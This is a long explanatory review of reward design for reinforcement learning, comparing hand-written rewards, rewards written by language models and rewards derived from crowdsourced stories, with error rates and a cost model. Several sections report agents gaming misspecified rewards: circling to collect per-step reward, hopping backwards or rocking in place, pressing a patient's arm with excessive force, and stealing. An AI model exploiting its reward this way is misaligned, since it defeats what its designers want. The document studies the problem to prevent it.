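Wang and colleagues' program then sent the code and the results back to the model with a request for a better version. The model removed the reward for holding the key and added one for getting further across the grid, which raised success to 67%. In the next version it increased the key and door rewards to 0.5, and success reached 78%. The final version replaced the reward for progress across the grid with a penalty for going 60 steps without moving. After full training with this version, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

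### How well the generated rewards worked

That was one successful example from a study of 13 simulated tasks, with ten random seeds in most conditions. Wang and colleagues compared the game's own reward, a reward the model wrote in response to a single request, a reward the model could revise up to three times, and a hand-written reward with tuned bonuses. A fifth condition gave the agent a general bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. At the setting used throughout the study, this bonus did not raise success in any of the grid worlds.

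These are the average success rates in five of the grid worlds, over the last 100 of 3,000 training attempts:

| Task | Game's reward only | Single request | With revisions | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
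| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On DoorKey-8×8, the revised rewards came close to the hand-written one, and on KeyCorridor they did far better. On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, the model's first rewards did worse than no added reward, and revising them recovered only part of the loss. Added rewards also hurt performance in FourRooms, whether a person or a model wrote them.

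The 58.3% for a single request on DoorKey-8×8 is an average of very different results. Some of the generated functions led to success almost every time and others almost never. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated functions with five random seeds each, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation. A designer who accepts the first function the model writes therefore takes a large risk, and training again with another seed is unlikely to fix a bad one.

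Two kinds of mistake recurred. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for completing the task. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and its agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. In the second, the model wrote code that didn't match the environment. For instance, it mixed up the numbers that stand for the agent's actions or used information fields that didn't exist. A few functions also had rewards too small to guide the agent.

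### Did the revisions help?

Besides the agent's results, the requests for revision included a list of common mistakes, along with warnings triggered by the trial run, such as a note that the agent was earning a lot of reward without succeeding.

Wang and colleagues removed these parts in turn. With only the numerical results left, success fell from 97.6% to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and from 86.7% to 11.5% on KeyCorridor. When they restored the list of mistakes but not the warnings, success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from this general list, which people had written in advance. The remaining differences from the full version were too noisy to show that the warnings helped.

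If the list is so useful, the model could have it from the start. In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues put the list and complete documentation of the environment into the first request. They then compared each first draft with its revised version, using ten seeds per model and task:

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, first draft | DoorKey-8×8, revised | KeyCorridor, first draft | KeyCorridor, revised |
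|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Most averages rose, but none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In another test, searching over several candidate functions gave higher averages than revision on both tasks, with the same number of model calls and training attempts.

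These results support letting a model write the reward, though they weaken the case for revision. With good documentation, first drafts from the stronger models often needed little repair. The model calls in the comparison cost only an estimated $9.49.

### What the prompt contains

The documentation is part of the specification effort. The complete prompt for these grid worlds defines the numbers that stand for 11 kinds of object, six colours, three object states and seven actions. It also lists nine information fields, including where the agent is and what it is carrying. The prompt then gives checks for common mistakes, which instruct the model to avoid repeated rewards, follow the documented meanings of actions, and make the extra rewards large enough to matter but smaller than the reward for success.

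People had to provide each of these fields in a form the generated code could use. Without this interface, the model would have to work from raw observations, a harder problem that Wang and colleagues leave open. The LIMEN experiments also showed that a reasonable reward can fail when the agent's observations are poor.

More description isn't always better, though. The reward function shown above relies on `event_text`, a field where the game describes events in words. Removing it from both the prompt and the environment reduced success on DoorKey-8×8 by only 2.2 percentage points, because the model could detect the key from what the agent was carrying. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. The generated code suggests that the event descriptions had led the model to write overly specific rules. The KeyCorridor result is uncertain, because each condition had only five seeds and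 the model wrote new functions for each.

### Measuring success

The revision process also requires a way to measure whether the agent is succeeding. This is easy in the grid worlds, where the agent either reaches the goal or doesn't. Wang and colleagues' program issued a loophole warning when the average reward exceeded 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time.

This rule failed on two tasks that require a simulated body to run or hop forward. Neither task has a success condition, so the recorded success rate was always zero. Every trial run with a high reward therefore triggered the warning, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward function. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checked whether the reward was rising or falling. That stopped the false warnings, but revision still didn't clearly improve the results.

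Eureka also needs a measure of success to choose between candidate rewards. So does CARD, which Su and colleagues cite for removing human feedback. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how CARD checks whether a reward ranks successful runs above failed ones. If nobody has defined success, the designer still has to solve much of the original problem.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that defining success can be as hard as writing the reward. The researchers wanted an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Finishing position is easy to record, but an agent that knocks other cars off the track may finish first. Sportsmanship has no obvious formula, and human experts usually judge it for commercial agents.

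Their system therefore compares agents instead of scoring them:

1. A language model writes ten reward functions, and the system keeps the five that agree best with earlier preferences, according to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.
2. It trains an agent on each of the five. A vision-language model receives video and driving data for every pair and picks the better agent.
3. A person watches the overall winner and comments on its driving. The language model uses the comments and the winning reward to write the next ten functions.

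After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent for longer. They ran the whole process ten times. They also tested a version in which a language model wrote the comments, and another in which a person commented but each round produced only one reward. They compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward function that experts had refined over time.

| Version | Agents within the limits on collisions and leaving the track | Agents that finished ahead of GT Sophy's average |
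|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

This is good evidence for a large reduction in human work. One person commented on one agent per round, and some of the resulting agents outperformed an agent whose reward had taken experts far longer to design. The same system produced agents that raced in reverse or drifted as much as possible, with a single run for each.

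The human comments still mattered a lot. The first and third versions differ only in who wrote the comments, yet the number of acceptable agents fell from ten to three. The vision-language model was reasonably good at choosing between agents, agreeing with human judges 74% of the time, compared with 79% agreement among the judges themselves. Explaining what was wrong with the driving was apparently much harder for the model.

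People also did some of the work outside the feedback loop. Ma and colleagues gave the model a list of the game's data fields, and they acknowledge that naming and explaining them properly took effort. They still needed a measure of acceptable driving to evaluate the final agents. They used time spent in contact with other cars, then added time spent off the track because some agents took illegal shortcuts. They set the limits at the highest values among five GT Sophy agents, so the standard for acceptable driving came from agents trained on a hand-written reward.

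### Generating the measure as well

Cardenoso and Caarls tried to automate this step too. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a description of the simulated machine and a one-sentence objective. A language model writes eight reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each. The model then works out what counts as good performance, proposes a way to measure it, and writes code to calculate the measure and rank the agents. The system repeats this to create three independent judges, which vote on the best reward. The winner becomes the starting point for the next eight functions.

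The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. Eureka received hand-written measures of success, while LEARN-Opt had to create its own. To test the final reward functions, they trained new agents with four random seeds that neither system had used in its search. These are the results on the researchers' own measures:

| Task and measure | Simulator's default reward | Eureka, average run | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, average run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
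|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: squared error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hovering: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged robot: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid robot: forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet: share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

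LEARN-Opt's best run beat the default reward on four of the five tasks, although some of the margins are within the noise. Without a hand-written measure, it did about as well as Eureka, which is impressive for such a small model. But for both systems, the average run was worse than the default reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a user needs several complete runs to find a good reward. Ten runs require training at least 400 agents per task.

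Someone also has to decide which of the ten runs was best. LEARN-Opt's judges choose between candidates within a run, but Cardenoso and Caarls used their hand-written measures to pick the best runs in the table. A user with no measure of success would have ten reward functions and no tested way of choosing between them.

Supplying a measure also improved the average run on four of the five tasks. On the hovering task, the distance from the target fell from 0.75 to 0.46, and the four-legged robot's speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01. Both are close to the results with the default reward. The humanoid and cabinet tasks improved negligibly, and pole balancing got worse.

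LEARN-Opt doesn't need the simulator's source code, but a person still has to describe the machine. Cardenoso and Caarls adapted their descriptions from the documentation of similar environments and filled in details from the source code. The pole-balancing description, for example, lists the meaning of every observation, the available action and the conditions that end a run. It also states that an upright pole has an angle of zero, which is most of what a program needs to measure success on that task.

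## Whether misspecification becomes less likely

A pipeline can save its designer work and still produce faulty rewards more often, so the risk of error needs its own comparison. The baseline is how often people make mistakes when they write rewards by hand. Researchers have measured this in a toy problem and in published work on self-driving cars. No one seems to have given designers and storytellers the same task and counted the faults in the resulting rewards. The pharmacy study compared the stories only with a reward for coming home with drugs, and a careful designer would have written a better reward than that.

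### How often hand-written rewards fail

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them doctoral students, to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent's goal is to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 for every other step works well.

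Participants had an hour, after which Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under each submitted function. Of the 30 functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had written a reward that fails in some layouts of a very simple world.

The main cause was that about 83% of participants rated each situation on its own. One of them chose 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Each number looks sensible, but the agent receives one of them at every step, and it does best under this function by staying at the water and drinking forever. In the smaller grid the food can be nine steps away, so the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before getting thirsty,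 and it receives −1 for every step back that it takes hungry and thirsty. Another participant explained this problem aloud, yet submitted a function that gives 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, which fails when the food and water are in opposite corners.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes the general problem. Designers make sure a reward works in the few scenarios they think of, and then the agent meets others. The paper suggests treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and having the agent avoid risks in situations the designer may not have considered. Stories have the same limitation as written rewards, since a storyteller also imagines particular circumstances.

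Trial and error adds another risk, because a reward designed that way can suit one learning algorithm, or one setting of it, and fail with others. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. In a separate survey they ran, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, each a different version of the four numbers. The functions' ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to their ranking at 0.8, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. One function gave roughly 5,000 to 20,000 hunger-free steps over all of training at 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8.

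The participants overfitted too. Of the 22 whose work allowed the test, 15 had tried and abandoned a function that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. (One bad result in three was enough to count, so the definition is broad.)

Quixote's designers also chose their parameters by looking at the resulting behaviour. For the bank robbery, Harrison and colleagues settled on a base reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, compared with a base reward of 10 and no discounting for the pharmacy. A story-based reward can therefore overfit as well.

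### Rewards for self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. Eight research teams explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. These teams presumably had more time and stronger incentives than the Hungry Thirsty participants, who had an hour and little at stake.

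Knox and colleagues could use nine of the ten reward functions to calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher total.

They also calculated how much risk each function tolerates. Let G be the total reward for an outcome and p the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

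p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash) = G(parked)

With the rewards from the earlier driving example (10 for a safe trip, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying parked), p is 5/6, or five safe trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, this means one crash every 55 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

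The comparison is a little unfair. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game. A low crash penalty can also be useful early in training, because an agent that loses a lot for every crash may learn not to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty as the driving improves. In any case, stories wouldn't have prevented this error, because the error is in the size of the penalty.

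### Different routes, different errors

The table compares the errors likely with each way of making a reward. The last column covers rewards that language models write from task descriptions.

| Error | Hand-written reward | Reward from stories | Language model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing norm | The designer didn't think of theft | Storytellers found paying too obvious to mention | The description gives the goal but not the manner |
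| Poor source | A few scenarios in the designer's head | Atypical or biased stories | An inaccurate task description |
| Faulty detection | A wrong variable or a coding slip | Missing events and false matches | Confused action numbers or invented data fields |
| Wrong size | Each state rated on its own | Frequency or word similarity used as a measure of importance | Small rewards that outweigh success |
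| Repeated reward | Driving in circles to collect "progress" | One action counted as several events | A payment for every step spent holding a key |
| Overfitting | Numbers tuned to one algorithm | Base reward and threshold tuned to one world | Revisions tuned to a poor measure of success |

Stories have an advantage in the first row because many people write them, and averaging reduces the effect of one person's lapse. If one storyteller in 60 forgets to mention paying, the event's weight in the pharmacy version of Quixote falls only from 1 to 59/60, whereas a designer who forgets it leaves it out. But a step that every storyteller considers too obvious to mention still gets no reward.

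Shared prejudices survive averaging too. If stories carry a culture's tacit values, as Riedl and Harrison hoped, they also carry its prejudices. If the shop assistant watches the teenagers in most stories about a shop, watching teenagers becomes a rewarded event, although no designer asked for it. The choice of stories also matters, as the system's name illustrates. WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* describes how Don Quixote read medieval literature and decided to become a knight.

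Quixote also avoids one form of the mistake that the Hungry Thirsty participants made. A trajectory tree would reward drinking once and then give nothing more until the next event, so the agent couldn't accumulate reward by drinking repeatedly. But the pharmacy version still rates each event separately, so two extra stories about weak drugs could change which drugs the toy agent buys.

### Does describing the manner help?

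The main argument that stories make misspecification less likely is that they describe how people do a task as well as what they achieve. In Georgia Tech's announcement of Quixote, for example, a robot that fetches a prescription earns rewards for waiting in line and paying. Rewarding the accepted steps makes other ways of doing the task less attractive, including ones the designer never imagined.

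Standard textbooks give nearly the opposite advice, which Knox and colleagues sum up as specifying how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. At least 13 of the 19 driving publications ignored this advice by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. This is good driving on an empty road, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

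Both positions seem right about different steps. Paying the pharmacist matters in itself, because otherwise the pharmacist loses money. A textbook author could call payment part of the outcome and say the original reward omitted it. Going to the bank is only the usual way to get cash. Stories mention both steps in the same way, and Quixote rewards both. In the toy tree, every branch passes through "withdraw money" before a purchase can earn anything. An agent that starts with enough cash would have to go to the bank anyway, or give up the rewards for buying the drugs and going home. This detour wastes a little time, but the mechanism is the same as with the lane changes.

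The protection also covers only events that the pipeline detects and weights properly. Georgia Tech's robot earns a reward for queueing only if the storytellers mention the queue and the environment contains one. In Pharmacy World, losing any one of three events made the agent steal. If matching software lost each event independently with a probability of 10%, it would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of losing at least one of those three.

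A hand-written penalty for theft needs only one working detector, so it is less likely to fail against theft than a reward derived from stories. But it does nothing about misconduct the designer didn't foresee, which even an imperfect set of stories may help prevent. Which approach is safer therefore depends on whether the designer already knows the most serious danger, which is obvious in the pharmacy example.

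### When a high score hides odd behaviour

A reward can also look successful because the measure of success omits the same thing the reward does. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark that puts published systems for generating rewards into a common framework. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write the reward functions from task descriptions and information about the environment, without using stories. They then asked whether high scores meant that the robots did what people wanted.

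Two of the researchers watched 257 clips without knowing which system had produced them. They rated *completion* (how fully the robot had achieved the task) and, for most clips, *naturalness* (whether it had done so in the way they expected). Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion, based on only 24 clips that both had rated, and 0.54 for naturalness, based on only 17. These are small samples, but it makes sense that people agree more readily on whether a drawer is open than on whether a robot opened it in the expected way.

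The completion ratings matched the benchmark's own scores to very different degrees:

| Group of tasks | Clips | Correlation between human ratings and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm handles objects | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo: simple simulated bodies move or balance | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax: a robot helps a person, for example by feeding them | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench: a humanoid robot walks or crawls | 67 | 0.26 |

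The correlation for Assistax is especially uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.76. The two lowest correlations, for Assistax and HumanoidBench, also have different explanations. On Assistax, people's ratings were higher than the benchmark scores because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target, so the score may well be the better guide there. On HumanoidBench, people's ratings were much lower than the benchmark scores because the official reward is given for upright, forward motion that the raters didn't recognise as walking or crawling.

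Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the official reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also hand-wrote two policies that earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. In Assistax, a policy for scratching an itch scored well on the official reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

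The fault lies partly with the official rewards, which are also hand-written and which most of the systems used to choose between candidates. The hopping policy shows that the official reward for walking is faulty, regardless of who writes the training reward. When the raters thought that a robot had completed its task, the way it did so was usually acceptable. Across all the tasks, only 11 of 75 such clips (15%) looked clearly unnatural. Few people would call hopping backwards a normal walk, but these figures are tentative because there were only two raters, both co-authors of the paper.

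The researchers point out that task descriptions usually don't say how to do the task. Stories are meant to fill this gap, but BIRD doesn't test whether they would. A story seems unlikely to help much with walking, since nobody narrates the movement of each leg. It might help with scratching the itch, since a storyteller could easily write that the carer scratched gently and stopped when the patient winced. Someone would then have to turn "gently" into a limit on force.

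### What a reader could catch before training

Errors in a reward function do less damage if someone finds them before the agent trains, but reading the function is a poor way to find them. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and asked which function in each pair better matched an expert's preferences. Participants picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. More time didn't reliably help. When they also saw each function's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, they were right 93% of the time.

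That score requires a ranking of example runs, and here the ranking of 12 runs came from the task's true measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes. The result still suggests that people judge behaviour more easily than numbers. Someone who can't foresee the effect of a 0.3 reward for being hungry may see at once that an agent shouldn't spend all its time at the water.

The usefulness of an automatic check depends on which runs it compares. While developing a new system, the BIRD researchers tested whether each generated reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random movement. All of the roughly 600 candidates passed, and the researchers dropped the test. The comparison between a crash and a parked car is just as simple, but seven of nine published rewards failed it, because it compares the desired behaviour with an alternative that a flawed reward might favour.

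The same arithmetic works for stories. Suppose "withdraw money" is missing from the toy corpus. An agent that asks the teller for cash and one that steals it both collect 10 + 6.7 + 6.7 + 10 = 33.3 points on the way to the strong drugs. Asking takes an extra step, so the agent that steals finishes 1 point ahead. A designer could work this out by hand if someone suggested comparing a run that includes theft.

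People without technical knowledge can read the stories and could notice a strange or prejudiced event. They are less likely to notice a missing step, because they probably take the same things for granted as the storytellers did. They also can't read everything the pipeline permits. In the bank-robbery study, a person could read the 60 short stories but not the 350,000 sequences that the software derived from them.

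Mistakes are probably easiest to spot in the mapping between events and actions. Anyone who sees "John sees Sally" matched with "John shows gun to Sally" can tell that the match is wrong, even without knowing about discount factors. Missing matches are even easier to list, since the bank-robbery version of Quixote has to identify them before it deletes the events. But the list doesn't show which deletions matter. To see that deleting "withdraw money" is dangerous, a reader would need to know that the agent can take money without asking.

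## Whether the total effort is lower

A designer who writes a penalty for theft has to know that the agent can take money without asking, and so does anyone who checks a list of unmatched events. This suggests a general argument that stories save no work:

1. A program can compute a reward only from what the environment exposes.
2. People write stories without knowing the environment.
3. So someone or something has to supply the link between the story and the environment.
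4. Supplying the link takes as much work as writing the reward by hand.

If all of this is true, stories only relocate effort. The first three claims are largely right, but the fourth doesn't follow from them.

### How far the premises hold

Every story-based reward so far has depended on information the environment provides, such as action labels in Quixote or game text in *Story Shaping*. Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs worked without a reward, but they didn't replace reinforcement learning, which still needs a reward.

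The claim that storytellers don't know the environment, one of the main attractions of stories, is less certain. Some did know it, including whoever wrote the thief's story in *Story Shaping*. Such a story needs less linking afterwards only because its author had already learned the map.

If the story and the environment use different terms, something has to connect them. Connecting them takes some work, but we can't tell how much from the difference in terms alone. To conclude that it takes as much work as writing a reward, we would need three more assumptions, any of which can be false: that each link serves only one task, that a person makes it, and that this person's time is as scarce as a reward designer's.

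### Ways to make the link cheaper

Some links can serve many tasks. The comic-strip classifier of normative behaviour worked in three different worlds. People can also share smaller pieces, such as definitions of commands. In *Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018), participants instructed a robot in a fixed core language, and some could also define new commands and use those that others had defined. The researchers concluded from the amount of typing that the definitions reduced effort. But participants still used an average of 54 core commands and 51 defined ones, so somebody still had to know the core language.

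Reuse also stops where the environment changes too much, as it did when *Story Shaping* moved to the fantasy game LIGHT. Even where reuse works, a shared part can take a lot of work to change. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Costs of Clone- and Platform-Oriented Software Reuse*, Krüger and Berger (2020) studied ordinary software through 26 interviews at a maker of network cameras and 57 publications. They confirmed that a shared platform costs more to build but makes each later product cheaper. They were surprised to find that passing on a change can cost more in a platform than among separate copies. A shared matching threshold could cause the same problem, because lowering it to recover "withdraw money" in the pharmacy might bring back false matches in the bank.

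Another way to save human work is to have a trained model supply the link. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), the paper on EARS, a language model replaced the human judge, though this required many more model calls than direct prompting. Replacing hours of human judgement with computing is a real reduction in specification effort.

However, a model can't recover a preference that the text doesn't contain. *Text2Reward* (2023) assumes that people seldom state exactly what they want on the first attempt. Someone who asks a robot to open a cabinet may not say whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door. Text2Reward therefore asks for feedback, such as "use the door handles". Giving feedback takes no programming skill, but someone still has to watch the robot and notice what is wrong.

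The remaining option is to have people who can't program write the stories. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues turned to crowdsourced stories because writing this kind of knowledge by hand was a "significant bottleneck". If programmers are scarce, a project may benefit from using storytellers even if the total hours rise.

How much programmers' time this frees depends on who turns the text into a reward. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), participants made up games and described them in plain language, but it took specialists to turn those descriptions into rewards. The researchers translated them by hand into a programming language they had created for the purpose and revised as they translated more games. They acknowledge that their translations may be somewhat arbitrary, and they excluded participants whose games needed too much interpretation.

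Plain language isn't always the easiest option for the writer. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), people editing work in a software tool reported a markedly higher workload when they could only type instructions than when they could also make changes directly. Adding typed instructions to direct editing made no significant difference to workload. The study wasn't about rewards, but it is a reason to measure how easy it is to write in plain language instead of assuming that it's easy.

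Creating the link always takes some effort. It can take much less effort than writing a reward by hand or, for a small task, much more.

### Counting the work in 9:05

The game 9:05 allows an unusually direct comparison because *Story Shaping* specifies the same wishes twice, once in the story and once in the list that scored the trained agents. The list belongs to a test version of the game, which has the same map and actions and gives 2 points for the shower and 2 for the Pop-Tart. This scoring is effectively a hand-written reward function, so an agent trained in the test version would have earned rewards for both events without any story.

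| What someone has to supply | Hand-written list | *Story Shaping* |
|---|---|---|
| Events to reward | Shower and Pop-Tart | One sentence that mentions both |
| Detection | Two tests in the game | A role-labelling model, verb frames, a way to convert commands into frames, a question-answering model, rules for building the graph, and a matching rule |
| Size of the rewards | Two numbers | ρ (the reward per match) and α (the weight on the story) |
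| Limit on repeats | Each event counts once | Only new triples count |

For this game alone, the list is clearly less work. The number of components exaggerates the difference, though, because the researchers didn't build most of them from scratch. They took the role-labelling model from an open-source project, used an existing table to convert its labels into verb frames, and kept published settings for the question-answering model. But someone still had to choose these parts, train the models and make them work together to reward two events that a programmer could have checked directly.

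The researchers wrote similar lists for their other human-written stories. Shopping has two entries (using a coupon and trying on the clothes) and See Doctor has four. Among the fantasy characters, the adventurer has eight, the thief two, and the thug and the "bum" one each. The lists for all seven stories total 20 entries and follow the stories closely. Writing 20 tests was probably still less work than assembling the pipeline.

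The experiments didn't include an agent trained on one of these lists, which would have been a useful comparison. If that agent had behaved as well as the one trained on the story, the story would have saved no work at this scale. If the story-trained agent had behaved better, perhaps because the story also rewarded steps the list omitted, that would have been evidence of a benefit that a count of components can't measure.

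A story may take less effort than a hand-written list of rewards when a game has hundreds of events worth rewarding. Each event needs another test in the list but only another clause in the story, provided that the graph can already represent the event. This could matter for a game like the school-prom one, which has more than 5,000 hand-written rules. But *Story Shaping* gives every matched triple the same reward, ρ, so the designer has to set individual numbers again if paying should count for more than greeting the shop assistant. The designer also has to check each new clause for a possible mismatch.

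If there are hundreds of games, the designer can reuse the components and write a new story for each game, as long as the games resemble one another. LIGHT was only the third game platform in the study, and it already needed a different way of building the graph.

### The break-even point

These considerations fit into a simple formula. Let F be the one-off cost of building and testing a pipeline. Let s be the cost of each task that uses it, including the stories, the checking and any repairs, and let h be the cost of writing, testing and repairing one reward by hand. For n tasks, the pipeline costs F + s·n and hand-writing costs h·n. Stories take less effort when

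F + s·n < h·n

If h is larger than s, this rearranges to

n > F / (h − s)

If h is equal to or smaller than s, the pipeline never pays for itself, however many tasks there are.

All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that F is 40 hours, h is 6 and s is 2. The break-even point is 40 / (6 − 2) = 10 tasks, where both methods take 60 hours. At 11 tasks, stories take 62 hours and hand-writing takes 66. Small changes in the assumptions move this point a long way:

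| Assumption (F = 40 hours throughout) | h | s | Stories take less effort after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 | 2 | 10 tasks |
| Checking and repairs add 3 hours to each story-based task | 6 | 5 | 40 tasks |
| A language model halves the work of hand-writing | 3 | 2 | 40 tasks |
| A language model cuts hand-writing to 90 minutes | 1.5 | 2 | Never |
| Each task also needs 10 hours of storytelling | 6 | 12 | Never |
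| The same, with a storyteller's hour counted as a fifth of a designer's | 6 | 4 | 20 tasks |

The rows about language models matter most for a designer choosing today. A model that can match stories to an environment can usually also write a reward from a plain description, so it reduces the effort of both routes. ChatGPT wrote stories for 9:05, but a language model could just as easily list two events and write the code to detect them. Better models therefore don't necessarily make stories the easier route, even when they reduce F and s.

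The storytelling rows are closer to Quixote than to *Story Shaping*, which needs only one story. At ten minutes per story, ten hours would produce 60 stories. Whether Quixote saves effort in this example depends on how one values a storyteller's hour, which depends partly on wages and partly on who is available.

The formula also applies only if all the tasks share one setup. With the starting figures, 15 tasks in a single environment take 40 + 15 × 2 = 70 hours using stories and 90 hours by hand. If the same tasks are spread over three environments that each need their own setup, stories take 3 × 40 + 15 × 2 = 150 hours. Each environment would need more than 10 tasks of its own for stories to save time there.

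Writing rewards by hand can also take less effort with practice. Krüger and Berger describe how organisations usually start by copying an existing system and adapting the copy, which takes little effort at first but becomes hard to maintain as the copies multiply. They conclude that this approach has more advantages than researchers usually assume. A reward designer can likewise reuse the reward from one pharmacy for a second, perhaps changing only a few lines, which would take much less effort than the original h.

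A fair estimate of h should still account for the errors that designers miss. More than half of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study submitted a reward that failed in some layouts, so the hour they spent understates the time needed to design a working reward. The time taken to write a story likewise understates the effort needed to build a working pipeline.

### What researchers have measured

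No published study seems to have timed people designing the same reward both from stories and by hand, so the real values of F, s and h are unknown. *Story Shaping* doesn't report how long its stories or lists took to write. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who selected or tuned rewards directly, with and without help.

In their 2025 study of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues had practitioners choose between ready-made reward functions. They also measured workload with a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average workload was 3.19 when participants saw only the reward functions, 1.96 when they also saw each function's score, and 1.83 when they saw a chart of the rankings as well.

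The average time to choose a reward fell by about half with the score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The score depends on a ranking of 12 example runs, and the measured time leaves out the work of ranking them, as Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge. In an ordinary project, an expert would have to watch and rank the runs, so some of the effort saved by the person choosing a reward would shift to the expert.

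In the 2026 study, where practitioners tuned the Lunar Lander weights themselves, the group that saw the score reported a workload about 30% lower, at 2.81 compared with 4.07. The individual results show how loosely effort and success were connected:

| Group | Adjustments to the weights | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 8 | 0% |
| Without the score | 21 | 0% |
| Without the score | 54 | 0% |
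| Without the score | 79 | 0% |
| Without the score | 86 | 99% |
| With the score | 5 | 100% |
| With the score | 16 | 0% |
| With the score | 19 | 60% |
| With the score | 55 | 17% |
| With the score | 80 | 100% |
| With the score | 89 | 99% |

One person succeeded after 5 adjustments, while another made 79 and never got an agent to land on the pad. When people differ this much, a study that timed only a few designers could easily get h wrong. It would also have to record whether the rewards worked, because four of the five people without the score spent their effort on weights that produced no successful landings.

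Here too, someone else had already done part of the work, because one of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. Muslimani and colleagues then had a program search for weights that agreed with those choices, with no manual tuning. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, which was significantly better than the result for people tuning without the score and statistically indistinguishable from the result for people who had it. Agents trained on the simulator's default reward landed on the pad 100% of the time.

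Watching 148 pairs of clips takes time but no programming, so it has some of the advantages expected of deriving rewards from stories. For a new task, though, someone would first have to choose the quantities that the reward can depend on.

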